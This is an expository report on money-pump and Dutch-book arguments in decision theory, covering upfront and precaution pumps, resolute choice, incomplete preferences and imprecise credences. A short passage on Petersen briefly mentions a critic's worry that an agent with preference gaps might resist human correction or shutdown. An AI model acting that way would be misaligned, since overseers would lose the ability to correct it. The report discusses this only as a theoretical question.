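The bookmaker can break the tie by paying her 10 cents for each bet she accepts. She takes the two morning bets because they bring her 20 cents that she would otherwise miss. She loses at least $1.70 whatever happens. Skyrms concludes that "seeing it coming" does not help.

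A threat to come back has little force unless the bookmaker would have a reason to carry it out, so Skyrms checks that he would have one. Suppose the bookmaker starts the day with the same credences as the agent and updates by Conditionalization. If the afternoon is wet, he values the bet on Juniper at $50, and she will pay $60 for it. He would want to sell it to her even if she had refused to deal with him in the morning. He needs to know her rule for revising her beliefs, which Skyrms assumes is public, but he needs no information about the horse or the weather that she lacks.

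Rabinowicz uses a persistent bookmaker in the same way to repair the Dutch book for Reflection. In his paper on Levi, he adds that the agent needn't predict her later choice. She only needs to believe that her decision about the early bets won't affect the later offer or her response to it. The early bets are fair by her present credences and come with a reward, so taking them improves her prospects however she responds later.

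Skyrms agreed with Maher and Levi that none of this requires anyone to adopt a rule for revising beliefs, or to stay coherent no matter what. Ulysses expected the Sirens' song to distort his judgment, so he had no reason to adjust his present opinions to match the ones he would have while listening.

### Trust after a mistake

The pump with repeated offers depends on predictions about situations that the agent could reach only by choosing irrationally. The game theorist Ken Binmore and others have objected that backward induction treats her as fully rational in those situations, even though reaching one would give her evidence that she may choose irrationally again.

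Gustafsson shows how this could protect the academic from exploitation. Suppose she expects that if she accepted the dean's opening offer, she would behave erratically, turning down both later offers and remaining an assistant professor. If she refuses it, she expects to choose sensibly and become an associate professor. She prefers the associate post, so she should refuse, and the dean gets nothing. Her expectations are consistent because accepting would be irrational, and she expects to behave erratically only after an irrational choice.

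To rule them out, the dean's defenders would have to say that she must trust her own judgment even after it has failed her, which is a demanding requirement. Rabinowicz suggested that in a short pump she could dismiss one lapse as an isolated mistake. She could, but this shows only that she is permitted to keep trusting herself, and the argument works only if she is required to.

The objection is weaker against Skyrms's repair. The woman at the racetrack does better by taking the morning bets however she answers in the afternoon, so she doesn't need to trust that her later choices will be rational.

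### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the problem by reversing the order of the offers and ending the dealing as soon as the agent accepts one. The dean now asks for money first.

```
Starts as full professor
1. Pay $20 to stay full professor, with no more offers?
   yes → full professor, $20 poorer
   no  → 2. Become associate professor?
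            yes → associate professor
            no  → 3. Become assistant professor?
                     yes → assistant professor
                     no  → full professor
```

At the last offer, she would trade the full professorship for the assistant post, which she prefers. Refusing the dean's earlier offer of the associate post would therefore make her an assistant professor. She would rather be an associate professor, so she would accept that offer. Refusing to pay the $20 would therefore make her an associate professor. She would rather be a full professor with $20 less, so she pays at once to keep the post she already has.

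Every choice that backward induction recommends here ends the sequence of offers, so a proof needs to assume that the agent judges well only as long as she has made no mistakes.

If refusing to pay is rational, she still has a clean record when she is offered the associate post, and she can trust herself to go on choosing well. If refusing that post is rational too, her record is still clean when the dean offers the assistant post, so she will accept it. But she likes the assistant post less than the associate post, so refusing the associate post was not rational after all. With a clean record, she would therefore accept the associate post. Refusing to pay then gives her the associate post when she could have been a full professor for $20, which isn't rational either, so she must pay.

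The proof does not establish how she would behave after a mistake. If she refused to pay and then chose erratically, the dean might gain nothing, but her refusal would already have been irrational.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz find no similar proof for the pump with repeated offers. In that pump, backward induction recommends that the agent accept the first offer, which leads to further choices. To show that refusing it is irrational, they would have to know that accepting leads to the full professorship. They can know this only if they can assume that she will choose rationally afterwards, and they can assume that only if accepting the first offer is rational.

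Rabinowicz had earlier claimed that no pump could have this advantage. He had described a similar series of choices in which an agent with circular preferences gives up a bonus she could have had by accepting every trade, but an exploiter gains no money when she gives it up. The new pump charges a fee at the beginning instead of offering a bonus at the end.

The fee can be enormous. In the *Ruinous Upfront Money Pump*, the exploiter begins by asking $1,000,000.02 to let the agent keep what she has. Each time she refuses, he offers the next good in the cycle for a cent less, until the last offer costs one cent. Suppose she always prefers one good to the next even if it costs a cent more, whatever their prices. Working back from the end, she would accept the one-cent offer, so she would accept the two-cent offer before it, and so on up to the opening demand, which means she pays $1,000,000.02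 at the start to keep what she already had.

There are just over a hundred million possible offers, and the exploiter makes only one of them. The assumption about the agent's preferences is demanding, because an academic on $5,000 a year would have to value the difference between two ranks at a sum she could not pay in a lifetime. The $20 version does not need such a demanding assumption, and for Gustafsson, any payment for something the agent could have kept for free is enough to reveal the fault in her preferences.

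### What the exploiter must know about her way of choosing

The dean relies on the same three facts about the academic's preferences in all three pumps. The academic prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, the associate post to the assistant post, and the full professorship with $20 less to the associate post. In each pump, she can finish in any of the three posts without paying, or as a full professor who is $20 poorer.

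What she does depends on her *choice rule*. A *myopic* agent treats each offer as if it were the only choice she would ever make. A *sophisticated* agent uses backward induction. A *resolute* agent chooses a plan at the start and keeps to it. The table covers only sophisticated agents who trust themselves throughout and resolute agents who can find a result worth planning for.

| | Myopic | Sophisticated | Resolute |
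|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pump | Makes all three trades: full professor, $20 poorer | Trades once, then stops: assistant professor | Gets the post she planned for and pays nothing |
| Repeated offers | Makes all three trades: full professor, $20 poorer | Makes all three trades: full professor, $20 poorer | Gets the post she planned for and pays nothing |
| Upfront pump | Refuses twice, then trades: assistant professor | Pays at once: full professor, $20 poorer | Gets the post she planned for and pays nothing |

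The Upfront pump fails against the myopic academic. When the dean asks for $20, the academic compares keeping her full professorship with keeping it and having $20 less, and refuses. She also refuses the associate post, which she likes less than her own, and then accepts the assistant post, which she prefers to her own. She has paid nothing, and the university owes her another $1,000 a year. The pump also fails against a naive academic, because she would never plan to pay for a post she could keep for free.

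So an exploiter who mistakes the agent's choice rule can fail even if he knows her preferences perfectly. If he takes a sophisticated agent for a myopic one and uses the standard pump, he again gives away an assistant professorship for nothing. If he knows only that she isn't resolute, his best choice among the three pumps is the one that repeats his offers, since it works on both myopic and sophisticated agents. A different pump is best for the argument against circular preferences, which concerns an ideally rational agent. That pump doesn't have to work on myopic people, but it has to work without the assumption that the agent trusts herself after a mistake.

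The exploiter must also make sure that the agent has the foresight his pump requires. In the Upfront pump, the academic pays because of two offers that the dean never makes. She has to know about them and believe that he would make them, even though either would commit the university to a higher salary. The same kind of knowledge protects her from exploitation in the standard pump.

The dean also has to judge the fee correctly. Suppose he asks for so much that she would rather have the associate post than pay. She refuses, and accepts the associate post when he offers it. She is then worse off by her own ranking than when she started, but he has made no money.

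Other philosophers have looked for pumps that work without any prediction of the agent's later choices. In Dougherty's "deluxe" pump, as Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe it, the agent starts with one unit of each of three goods, such as three flavors of ice cream. The exploiter makes three offers, each to exchange a unit of one flavor for a unit of another, and charges a small fee for the last. If she accepts them all, she ends up with the same three units and less money. She prefers to make each exchange whatever she does about the others, so the exploiter doesn't have to know whether she is myopic or sophisticated. But the goods must come in units, which rules out goods such as professorships, and her preference for another unit must not depend on how many she already has. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that accepting one exchange might still affect how sensibly she deals with the next.

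John Cantwell proposed a pump that lets the agent choose between three branches. On each branch, she pays for something she could have had for free on another. The exploiter cannot tell which branch she will take, so he may have to give her a good she prefers to her own in order to collect the fee, and she may well end up better off than she started.

### Keeping to a plan

A resolute agent avoids all three pumps. She considers every outcome she could reach, picks one that she would choose if she could have any of them, and follows a plan that leads to it. The academic, if resolute, would never plan to be a full professor with $20 less when she could be one without paying. McClennen, who proposed this way of choosing, thought its advantages made it more rational than backward induction.

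A resolute agent with cyclic preferences may be unable to choose a result at all. Rabinowicz distinguishes *benign* cycles from *vicious* ones. In a benign cycle, the agent can rationally choose an option from the whole set, even though she prefers another option when she compares only the two. In a vicious cycle, no choice from the whole set is rational, so a resolute agent has no plan to follow. McClennen ruled out vicious cycles by assuming that a reasonable way of evaluating options always leaves something acceptable. A benign cycle doesn't help a sophisticated agent, because the exploiter never lets her choose from the whole set.

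An agent who has a plan still has to carry it out. Suppose the academic in the standard pump decides to accept two trades and remain an associate professor. When the dean then offers her the full professorship for $20, she has to turn down something she prefers to what she holds. McClennen's explanation in 1990 was that adopting the plan changes her preferences, so that by then she prefers the associate post.

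Gustafsson answers that if an agent has to give up her circular preferences to avoid losing money, the argument against them has succeeded. A 2016 psychological study found that real people don't let anyone pump them indefinitely. Gustafsson doesn't see this as a problem for the argument, because if people stop by changing their preferences, they have done what it recommends. He also argues that a plan that alters the agent's preferences, or makes her unable to deviate, is an extra option that the original decision tree doesn't contain. For Odysseus, sailing past the Sirens tied to the mast and sailing past them untied were different options. If the extra option is available, someone can attach a cost to it that makes it unattractive, and the original pump works again.

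Rabinowicz is more sympathetic on this point. He writes that a resolute agent "is not a robot". She could abandon her plan at any stage, and each time she decides not to. Since she makes a series of choices within the original tree, he sees no reason to redraw it.

If her preferences have not changed, however, she is turning down what she now wants more. Gustafsson considers that irrational, since her preferences are supposed to include everything she cares about. He relies on what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Under this principle, the fact that the academic could once have had the full professorship for free has no bearing on what she should do now that she can't.

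McClennen later suggested that a resolute agent might care about steadfastness itself. She would then see being a full professor with $20 less as a different outcome if she reached it by breaking her resolution, and she could dislike that outcome without changing how she ranks the posts. Gustafsson replies that having made a decision is not in itself a reason to stick to it, and that the lost chance to keep the post for free is a sunk cost. This reply is weaker than his answer to the idea of changing preferences. He acknowledges that it restricts what people may rationally care about, which a purely formal theory of decision would not do. Someone who values keeping her resolutions, as many people do, has a consistent reason to refuse the dean's offer, and a money pump alone does not show that refusing is irrational.

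A similar disagreement concerns *self-regulation*, a rule that Arif Ahmed proposed. A self-regulating agent avoids, if she can, any choice that might lead by rational steps to a result she would have rejected at the outset. She therefore refuses to pay in the Upfront pump. Gustafsson objects that, by the proof from a clean record, her refusal is still irrational. Ahmed replies that she still hasn't lost any money. An exploiter's profit depends on what she will do rather than what she ought to do, so Ahmed's reply is the one that matters to him.

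Rabinowicz takes a position between McClennen and Gustafsson. He regards resoluteness as a kind of self-control, which people have to varying degrees and can improve with practice. It is good to have, but rationality doesn't require it. Whether a decision is rational depends on what the agent believes and values when she makes it. If she can't control what she will do next month, she has to allow for that. He recommends *wise choice*, in which the agent considers only plans she expects to carry out if she adopts them. She will act like a resolute agent if she has enough self-control, and may act like a sophisticated one if she has very little.

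The exploiter therefore has to know how long her resolutions last as well as which rule she follows. Rabinowicz notes that self-control tends to be stronger over short periods than over long ones. A dean who makes no progress with several offers in one afternoon might do better by making one offer a year.

### The cost of deciding piecemeal

Rabinowicz helped to design the two pumps that work against agents with foresight, but he doesn't think they prove that circular preferences are irrational. In his view, the academic loses money because she leaves each decision until the dean makes the offer. If she settled all her answers at the start, she could see that three refusals would leave her with her own contract and all her money. Rabinowicz takes these pumps, like ordinary Dutch books, as a warning only to people who want to decide piecemeal. Settling everything in advance is harder when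 choices are spread over years than when they are offered together, so he thinks money pumps and diachronic Dutch books give people a somewhat stronger practical reason to be coherent than Dutch books whose bets all come at once.

He also thinks that good grounds for a preference can outweigh the trouble it causes. In an example from George Schumm, a shopper compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a blue and a green ball. The shades vary so little that, between any two boxes, she can see a difference in only one color. She prefers the box with the nicer ball of that color, so her preferences can run in a circle. Preferences based on many criteria can do the same. With a hundred options and a hundred criteria, each option can lose to the next on ninety-nine criteria, and the last can lose to the first on ninety-nine.

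Rabinowicz compares such people to the agent who fears brainwashing, who reasonably distrusts her later beliefs even though a persistent bookmaker can make her pay for it. He concedes that the cases differ, because she expects her judgment to get worse, whereas the academic expects her preferences to stay exactly the same.

His other comparison is with a married couple who share their money but make their own trades. Suppose the wife prefers *y* to *x* and *x* to *z*, while her husband prefers *z* to *y*. An exploiter can let her trade *x* for *y*, let him trade *y* for *z* and let her trade *z* back for *x*, charging a fee each time. The couple lose money although neither has circular preferences and both know what is going on. Rabinowicz sees a person's decisions at different times in much the same way. It would be better if they were coordinated, but each can be rational even if they aren't.

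Brian Hedden gives a similar defense. He compares the agent at different times to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two people who each choose rationally both end up worse off than they could have been. Gustafsson answers that those players want different things, as the husband and wife do, whereas the academic wants the same things at every stage. She also always knows what she has already done, so she ought to be able to cooperate with herself. Another objection, which Levi also pressed, is that when the dean makes his opening offer, she can't guarantee that she will keep her contract for free. Gustafsson gives a related reply, that she can't guarantee this because her preferences are circular.

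That correctly identifies the source of her loss, so the comparison with the couple fails. But it doesn't address the shopper's reasons for preferring each box to the next, and Rabinowicz can still ask why a preference with good reasons behind it should count as irrational because it costs her money. He doesn't think a money pump can establish transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*, though he does think transitivity has a strong claim to be a rule of rationality.

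## Agents who do not know which offers will come

A bookmaker who comes back after a refusal can exploit an agent with foresight, but only if she expects him to come back. Often she will be unsure whether he will. The Dutch book against people who violate Reflection is a convenient case for calculating how sure she has to be. The calculation is original to this report.

The agent in that book fears brainwashing. She has credence 1/5 in E, the proposition that her credence in A will later be at most 1/2, and credence 3/4 in A given E. Suppose the bookmaker offers her the two early bets as a single package and, if E comes true, offers her 10 for the later bet on A, which pays 20. He also pays her 0.1 for each bet she accepts. She is certain that he will make the later offer if she takes the package, and she assigns probability p to his making it if she refuses.

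- Both bets in the package are fair by her present credences, so the package is worth its reward, 0.2.
- If E comes true, she will accept the later offer and sell for 10 a bet that she now values at 15. With the reward, that costs her 4.9, and since E has a 1/5 chance, her expected cost is 0.98.
- Accepting the package is therefore worth 0.2 − 0.98 = −0.78 to her.
- Refusing it is worth −0.98p.

She accepts if 0.98p is greater than 0.78, where p is her probability that he will return, so p must exceed about 0.80. If she thinks he is only 50% likely to return, refusing costs her 0.49 on average, which is less than 0.78, so she refuses.

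The bookmaker can lower this threshold by paying more at the start. Suppose he attaches a reward of R to the package and only a token amount to the later bet. Accepting is then worth about R − 1 to her and refusing is worth −p, so she accepts if R is greater than 1 − p. He keeps 1 − R whatever happens. If she thinks there is an even chance that he will return, he can pay her slightly more than 0.5 and keep slightly less than 0.5. In general, he can guarantee himself almost p, but he has to know how likely she thinks he is to return. If he overestimates this, he offers too little and she turns him down.

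She may also doubt that the later offer will come if she *accepts* the package. Her choice depends on how much accepting changes the offer's probability. If she thinks the offer is 60% likely whatever she does, any reward is enough to make her accept.

If the bookmaker has already decided whether he would return with a later offer, he knows something the agent doesn't, and that may be why she loses. He can remove this advantage by promising to spin a wheel if she refuses, with a known chance p of making the later offer. She then knows everything he knows, and she still accepts and loses.

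### Preferences with gaps

An agent's ignorance of future offers matters most when she cannot compare some of her options. Her preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, describes someone who must choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two equal pots of money would make her prefer that pot. But she may still have no preference after the dollar is added. In that case she has a *preferential gap* between the egg and the album, and her preferences are incomplete.

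A gap in someone's preferences can't be treated as a tie between the options. *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of someone who has no preference between mushroom and anchovy pizza, or between anchovy and pepperoni, but prefers pepperoni to mushroom. If having no preference meant valuing two pizzas equally, this person would value all three equally and so wouldn't prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Such a person is a little like a committee that can't agree on some of its choices.

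Suppose the agent owns the egg, and an exploiter offers her two swaps. Thornley credits the idea to the philosopher Ruth Chang.

```
Starts with the egg
1. Swap it for the album?
   no  → egg
   yes → 2. Swap the album for the egg and pay $1?
            no  → album
            yes → egg, $1 poorer
```

Neither swap goes against her preferences, but if she makes both, she has paid a dollar for an egg she already owned. Whether she can avoid this depends on what she knows and remembers.

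| | Takes account of what she gave up | Ignores what she gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Knows both offers from the start | Keeps the egg, or swaps once and keeps the album | Keeps the egg, to be safe |
| Learns of each offer when it comes | Keeps the egg, or swaps once and keeps the album | May make both swaps and lose $1 |

If she knows both offers but ignores the past, she can't rule out buying the egg back. The first swap cannot lead to anything she prefers to the egg, and it might lead to something worse, so she has a reason to refuse it. If she doesn't know about the second offer, she has no such reason. But when the second offer comes, she can decline it because she remembers that she once had the egg without paying for it.

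Memory also protects her in longer series of trades, if she can always keep what she has and her preferences are transitive. Her rule is never to accept anything worse than an option she has already given up or turned down. An argument, again this report's own, shows that she can always follow this rule without knowing which offers will come. Suppose that no past option is better than what she holds now. If a new offer is better than what she holds, she can accept it, because any past option better than the offer would, by transitivity, also be better than what she holds. If the offer is not better, she can decline it, and still no past option is better than what she holds. She therefore never has to refuse something she prefers to what she holds, and never finishes with something worse than she could have kept.

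The argument fails if she can't always keep what she has. Suppose she gives up the egg for a voucher that she believes she can exchange for the album, then finds that she can exchange it only for the egg less $1 or the egg less $2. Both are worse than the egg, so the rule forbids both. Someone who preferred the album to the egg could make the same mistake, so the gap in her preferences doesn't cause the problem.

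### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

Gustafsson does not think the two swaps are a good enough argument for completeness, because the agent might keep the album. The exploiter would then have traded an album for an egg, which he may not have wanted to do. So in *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson constructs a longer scheme, the Precaution Money Pump, in which the agent has to pay.

```
Starts with the egg
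1. Pay $1 to keep the egg, with no more offers?
   yes → egg, $1 poorer
   no  → 2. Pay $2 to keep the egg, with no more offers?
            yes → egg, $2 poorer
            no  → 3. Swap the egg for the album?
                     yes → album
                     no  → 4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1?
                              yes → album, $1 poorer
                              no  → egg
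```

None of these small payments gives the agent a preference between the egg and the album. She works backward from the last offer and also follows a rule of precaution. She rejects any course of action that might end in something worse than the alternative and can't end in anything she prefers to the alternative.

At the fourth offer, she might choose either way. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with the album and $1 less, which is worse than having the album, and it couldn't lead to anything she prefers to the album. So she would accept the third offer. At the second offer, she would then choose between the egg with $2 less and the album, and again she might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore cost her $2, and it couldn't get her anything she prefers to the egg with $1 less. So she pays the dollar, although she could have kept the egg for free by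 refusing all four offers.

This scheme works only if she knows about the later offers. If she doesn't, she will see no reason to pay a dollar for her own egg. The exploiter can use the two swaps against an agent who doesn't know his plans, but he can't count on her making both.

Gustafsson derives the rule of precaution from several other principles, most importantly Decision-Tree Separability, which he also uses against resolute agents. Once she has swapped the egg for the album, she can no longer have the egg for free, so by this principle taking it back with $1 less is as reasonable as keeping the album. But making both swaps is irrational, since she has knowingly paid for what she could have kept. He concludes that the first swap must be the mistake. He also holds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent actually does later, so the first swap is a mistake even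 if she goes on to keep the album.

### Thornley's reply

Writers on AI safety have often claimed that "coherence theorems" show that an agent must act as if it were maximizing expected utility, or else it will sometimes choose an option that is worse by its own standards than another available option. In an essay on artificial agents, Thornley argues that no such theorem exists. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility exactly when its preferences are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions. Their theorem is not about exploitation. Money-pump arguments are supposed to connect these conditions to exploitation, but they rest on assumptions that may be false. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions assume completeness, so if the argument for completeness fails, they don't apply to agents with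 incomplete preferences.

Thornley proposes that an agent never choose an option worse than one it previously turned down. This policy blocks the Precaution Money Pump as well as the two swaps. An agent who has refused to pay $1 for the egg will not later pay $2, and one who has refused the album will not later accept it with $1 less, so the agent can safely decline the first offer.

Thornley also argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if the agent knows the trades in advance and can reason backward. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy rules out B because B is worse than A. If the agent preferred B to C, C would also be worse than A. An agent that knew this choice was coming would therefore have taken A and never reached it. Advance knowledge is needed only for this last step, and memory is enough where the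 agent can always keep what it has.

Gustafsson would answer that the policy gives weight to options that are no longer available. He considers someone who is certain that she will settle later choices by a tie-breaking rule that favors the album. He agrees that his argument would fail if breaking the rule were irrational, but denies that it is. I don't think Thornley needs breaking the rule to be irrational. The academic with circular preferences could keep to her plan only by turning down something she wanted more. The owner of the egg has no preference between the album and the egg with $1 less, so she can keep the album every time without acting against any preference. An exploiter can get nothing from her if she does, and if she knows that she will, it is hard to see what precaution requires her to avoid.

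The policy needs transitive preferences. A reader of Thornley's essay imagined an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. Offered a choice of A or C, it takes C. It then pays a penny to exchange C for B, and another penny to exchange B for A. It ends up two cents poorer with A, which it could have had at the start. If it follows the policy, it has to refuse B after turning down A, although it prefers B to C. An agent that knew the offers in advance could avoid the loss by taking A at once, because it would see that choosing C leads to A with two cents less.

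He replied that he had become less convinced that people predicting the behavior of advanced artificial agents should assume that such agents know their trades in advance. Without that assumption, the reader's scheme seemed to him to work, so there might be some reason to expect these agents to have transitive preferences after all. This doubt weakens his case against completeness less, because an agent with transitive preferences can use memory alone to keep its preferential gaps from being exploited.

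Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how an artificial agent behaves, though he doesn't develop the point. The memory policy does make an agent with gaps in its preferences look more decisive than it is. After swapping the egg for the album, the agent will always refuse to take back the egg with $1 less. An observer who saw only that choice might conclude that the agent preferred the album.

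### Offers the agent has never thought of

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, distinguishes an agent that knows which choices are coming, one that assigns probabilities to the possibilities, and one that has never considered some of them. His rule is similar to Thornley's. The agent may pick any currently acceptable plan that was not worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that, in the first two cases, an agent with incomplete preferences who follows this rule will not carry out a plan worse than another it could have followed.

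In the third case, the agent may choose an option and then discover that the other path would have led to something better. Petersen points out that complete preferences would not have prevented this. Memory still affects what the agent does next. If the new offers involve only options it already knew about, it can choose as freely as before. If they involve new options, it may have to reject one that it can't compare with what it has, as the album's owner must when unexpectedly offered the egg for $1 less.

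Petersen proves a limit on this effect. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two options in the same class but never two in different classes. Then its choice between the best options in each class remains open, however many surprises it meets. This limit might not apply to the owner of the egg and the album. If the egg with a million dollars would be better than the album, she can compare options across the two classes.

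In the discussion of Petersen's article, a critic objected that an agent following the rule picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replied that the agent could have picked a different plan. A mule that can't compare hay with water may walk towards either, and once it has set off we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred one to the other. The critic was worried about whether people could correct or shut down such an agent, and its behavior after choosing a plan may be what matters for that. Neither point gives an exploiter a way to take the agent's money.

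### Elga's two bets

Credences can have gaps too. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls from a bag a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Many philosophers think that the evidence doesn't support any exact credence that the next object will be toothpaste, and that your credence should be a range, such as 10% to 80%. Such credences are called *imprecise* or *unsharp*. Elga argues that a perfectly rational agent never has them.

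His argument uses two bets on a proposition H.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |

The agent is offered bet A and then, as soon as she has decided about it, bet B. She knows all this from the start, and she also knows that her opinion about H won't change in between. She cares only about money. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent in this position will accept at least one bet, since accepting both would certainly leave her $5 better off than rejecting both.

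An agent with an exact credence in H will always want to accept at least one of the two bets, because bet A is favorable if her credence is below 60% and bet B is favorable if it is above 40%. But for an agent whose credence runs from 10% to 80%, each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other. It seems that she may refuse either bet, and so may refuse both.

An agent who refuses both of Elga's bets loses no money. She only misses a sure gain, like the agent with a range of probabilities who buys too few of de Finetti and Savage's tickets. Elga's premise also depends on her knowing about bet B when she decides about bet A. If she didn't know bet B was coming, refusing bet A would be ordinary caution.

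Some defenders of imprecise credences accept that she may refuse both bets. Isaac Levi held that a rational agent need not use the same probability in both decisions. Elga finds this implausible but says he has no further argument against it. Other defenders look for a rule that forbids refusing both. The simplest is to bet according to the middle of the range, here 45%. Elga objects that anyone who thinks the evidence is too vague for an exact credence should also think it too vague for exact betting odds.

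He then considers three rules that connect the two decisions.

- *Narrowing.* Refusing bet A narrows the agent's credence to between 60% and 80%, so she will accept bet B. Elga replies that by the same rule, putting on a rain poncho would make her more confident of rain, although her choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.
- *Planning.* When she refuses bet A, she forms a plan to accept bet B and then keeps to it.
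- *Sequences.* Each refusal is permissible, but refusing both is an irrational sequence of actions.

Elga argues against the last two rules by comparing two situations. In one, an agent called Sally has refused bet A and is then offered bet B. In the other, she is offered only bet B. Bet B has the same monetary consequences in both, her beliefs about H are the same, and she cares only about money. Elga concludes that she must be under the same rational requirements in both. He says that a rule against breaking plans is no better as a rule of rationality than a rule against breaking mirrors if she doesn't mind breaking a plan.

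This is the same disagreement as the one about the egg. Elga's comparison seems to show that Sally's earlier refusal can't make it irrational for her to refuse bet B. But she can still accept bet B *because* she refused bet A. Her own standards allow this, and it keeps her from missing the $5. That doesn't satisfy Elga, who wants a rule that makes the double refusal irrational, but it is enough if the question is only whether imprecise credences must lead to bad results.

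Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also think that an agent with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and that Elga's assumptions are too strong. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, another reply, discusses Elga's principle about sequences of choices separately from his claim that no promising theory of imprecise credences obeys it.

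Elga withdrew part of the second claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), accepting an objection that he credits to Teddy Seidenfeld and, independently, to Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. The objection concerns agents who judge an option by its lowest expected value across their range of credences. With a range from 10% to 80%, such an agent would refuse either bet by itself, because the lowest expected value is −$5 for bet A and −$7.50 for bet B. But if she knows about both bets, she can predict that she would accept bet B after accepting bet A, to secure the $5, and would refuse bet B after refusing bet A, which would leave her with nothing, so she accepts both.

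Her escape depends on expecting bet B. Suppose she thinks bet B will come with probability q, whether or not she accepts bet A. (This extension is this report's own.) If she accepts bet A, she gets $5 if bet B comes. Otherwise she is left with bet A alone, whose lowest expected value is −$5. The lowest expected value of accepting is therefore 5q − 5(1 − q), or 10q − 5 dollars. If she refuses bet A, she will also refuse bet B and get nothing. So she accepts bet A only if q is more than 1/2. If she thinks bet B is less likely than that and it comes anyway, she refuses both bets and misses the $5. It would be harsh to call her irrational for this, since she had reason to think she might be left with bet A alone.

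This way of choosing has a drawback that Elga mentions. It sometimes requires an agent to pay to *avoid* receiving relevant information.

### Avoiding loss without being consistent

Missing a sure gain is a different failure from suffering a sure loss, and *On money pumps* (Cubitt and Sugden 2001) has a separate requirement for each. Roughly, an agent is *invulnerable* if no money pump works against her, and *maximally opportunist* if she takes the sure gains open to her. Cubitt and Sugden prove that behavior can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard assumptions about consistency.

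The academic with circular preferences can illustrate this, though the example is not theirs. Suppose she records every contract she has held or been offered, and how much money she would have had with it. She refuses any trade that would give her a post with less money than she could have had with the same post before. If someone offers her more money with the post she already holds, she accepts. Otherwise she does whatever she likes. When the dean begins his offers, she exchanges the full professorship for the assistant post and the assistant post for the associate post. She then refuses to pay $20 for the full professorship, because her record shows that she once had it without paying.

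She can always follow this rule, for the same reason the owner of the egg can follow hers. "The same post with more money" is a transitive relation, even though her preferences among the posts are not. No series of trades can make her pay for something she could have kept for free, and she never turns down free money for the post she holds. Her choices between *different* posts can still form a cycle or depend on which other posts are on offer. She needs only her record to follow the rule, whereas a resolute agent needs to know the offers in order to choose a plan.

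Gustafsson objects that resolute agents turn down what they now want more. This is a fair criticism of the resolute agent as an ideally rational agent, though it doesn't apply to the owner of the egg. But Cubitt and Sugden's result is about behavior, and the dean cannot profit from the resolute agent's behavior.

Cubitt and Sugden identify two further conditions that, together with maximal opportunism, produce consistent choices. An agent who meets all three chooses as if she ranked her options in a single order. She also obeys the *sure-thing principle*, by which a choice between two gambles should not depend on circumstances in which both have the same result. Anyone who uses money pumps to defend these standards therefore has to defend the two extra conditions.

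## Strategic odds-setting and competition between exploiters

In de Finetti's betting game, the agent posts prices and her opponent then chooses which side of each bet to take. If she knows something about him, she can do better than post her own credences. Suppose she thinks there is a 1/2 chance of rain and knows that her only customer thinks the chance is 0.7. If she charges $50 for a $100 bet on rain, she expects to break even. If she charges $69, he still buys, and she expects to make $19. She can price the bet against rain at $31, so her prices are coherent and no one can use a Dutch book to show that they differ from her credences. An observer who inferred her credence from her prices would get 0.69, which is much closer to the customer's credence than to hers.

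### De Finetti's worry about opponents

According to Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, de Finetti was concerned that the prices an agent announces might reflect what she expects her opponent to think. In a footnote he added in 1964 to his 1937 essay, he also worried that the people who accept her bets may know more than she does, or may even know the result. Morris (1997) quotes the footnote in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*.

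Morris gives an example in which a sensible person can behave strangely when she takes this into account. Before seeing any evidence, one person gives an event a probability of 5/6 and another gives it 1/2. Each then privately sees a sign, good or bad, that is right two times out of three. All this is common knowledge between them, except which signs they saw. An outsider names a price for a $100 bet on the event, and the bet takes place only if the first person agrees to buy it and the second agrees to sell it.

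Suppose the first person has seen a bad sign, which lowers her credence to 5/7, or about 71%.

- At $70, she buys. The second person would sell at this price whichever sign he had seen, so she learns nothing from his agreeing.
- At $60, she refuses. He would sell only if he too had seen a bad sign, and in that case her credence should be 5/9, or about 56%.
- At $50, she buys again, because the price is low enough even if he has seen a bad sign.

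Where the game has several equilibria, Morris assumes the one with the most betting. A bookmaker who made test offers to find her betting quotient would conclude from her refusal at $60 that it was below 0.6. He would be wrong about her credence, and her willingness to pay $70 would look like a mistake.

People in Morris's model behave more regularly when the private evidence varies smoothly instead of being simply good or bad. They buy at low prices, sell at high ones and refuse to bet in between. A gap between someone's buying and selling prices may therefore come from fear of better-informed opponents, even if her credence is exact. In one of Morris's examples, the two people bet with each other only if their initial odds differ by more than a factor of four.

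De Finetti's answer was to remove the opponent. The agent announces a number *x* for a proposition and pays a penalty of (1 − *x*)² if it is true and *x*² if it is false. If her credence is *p*, the penalty she expects is

*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = (*x* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

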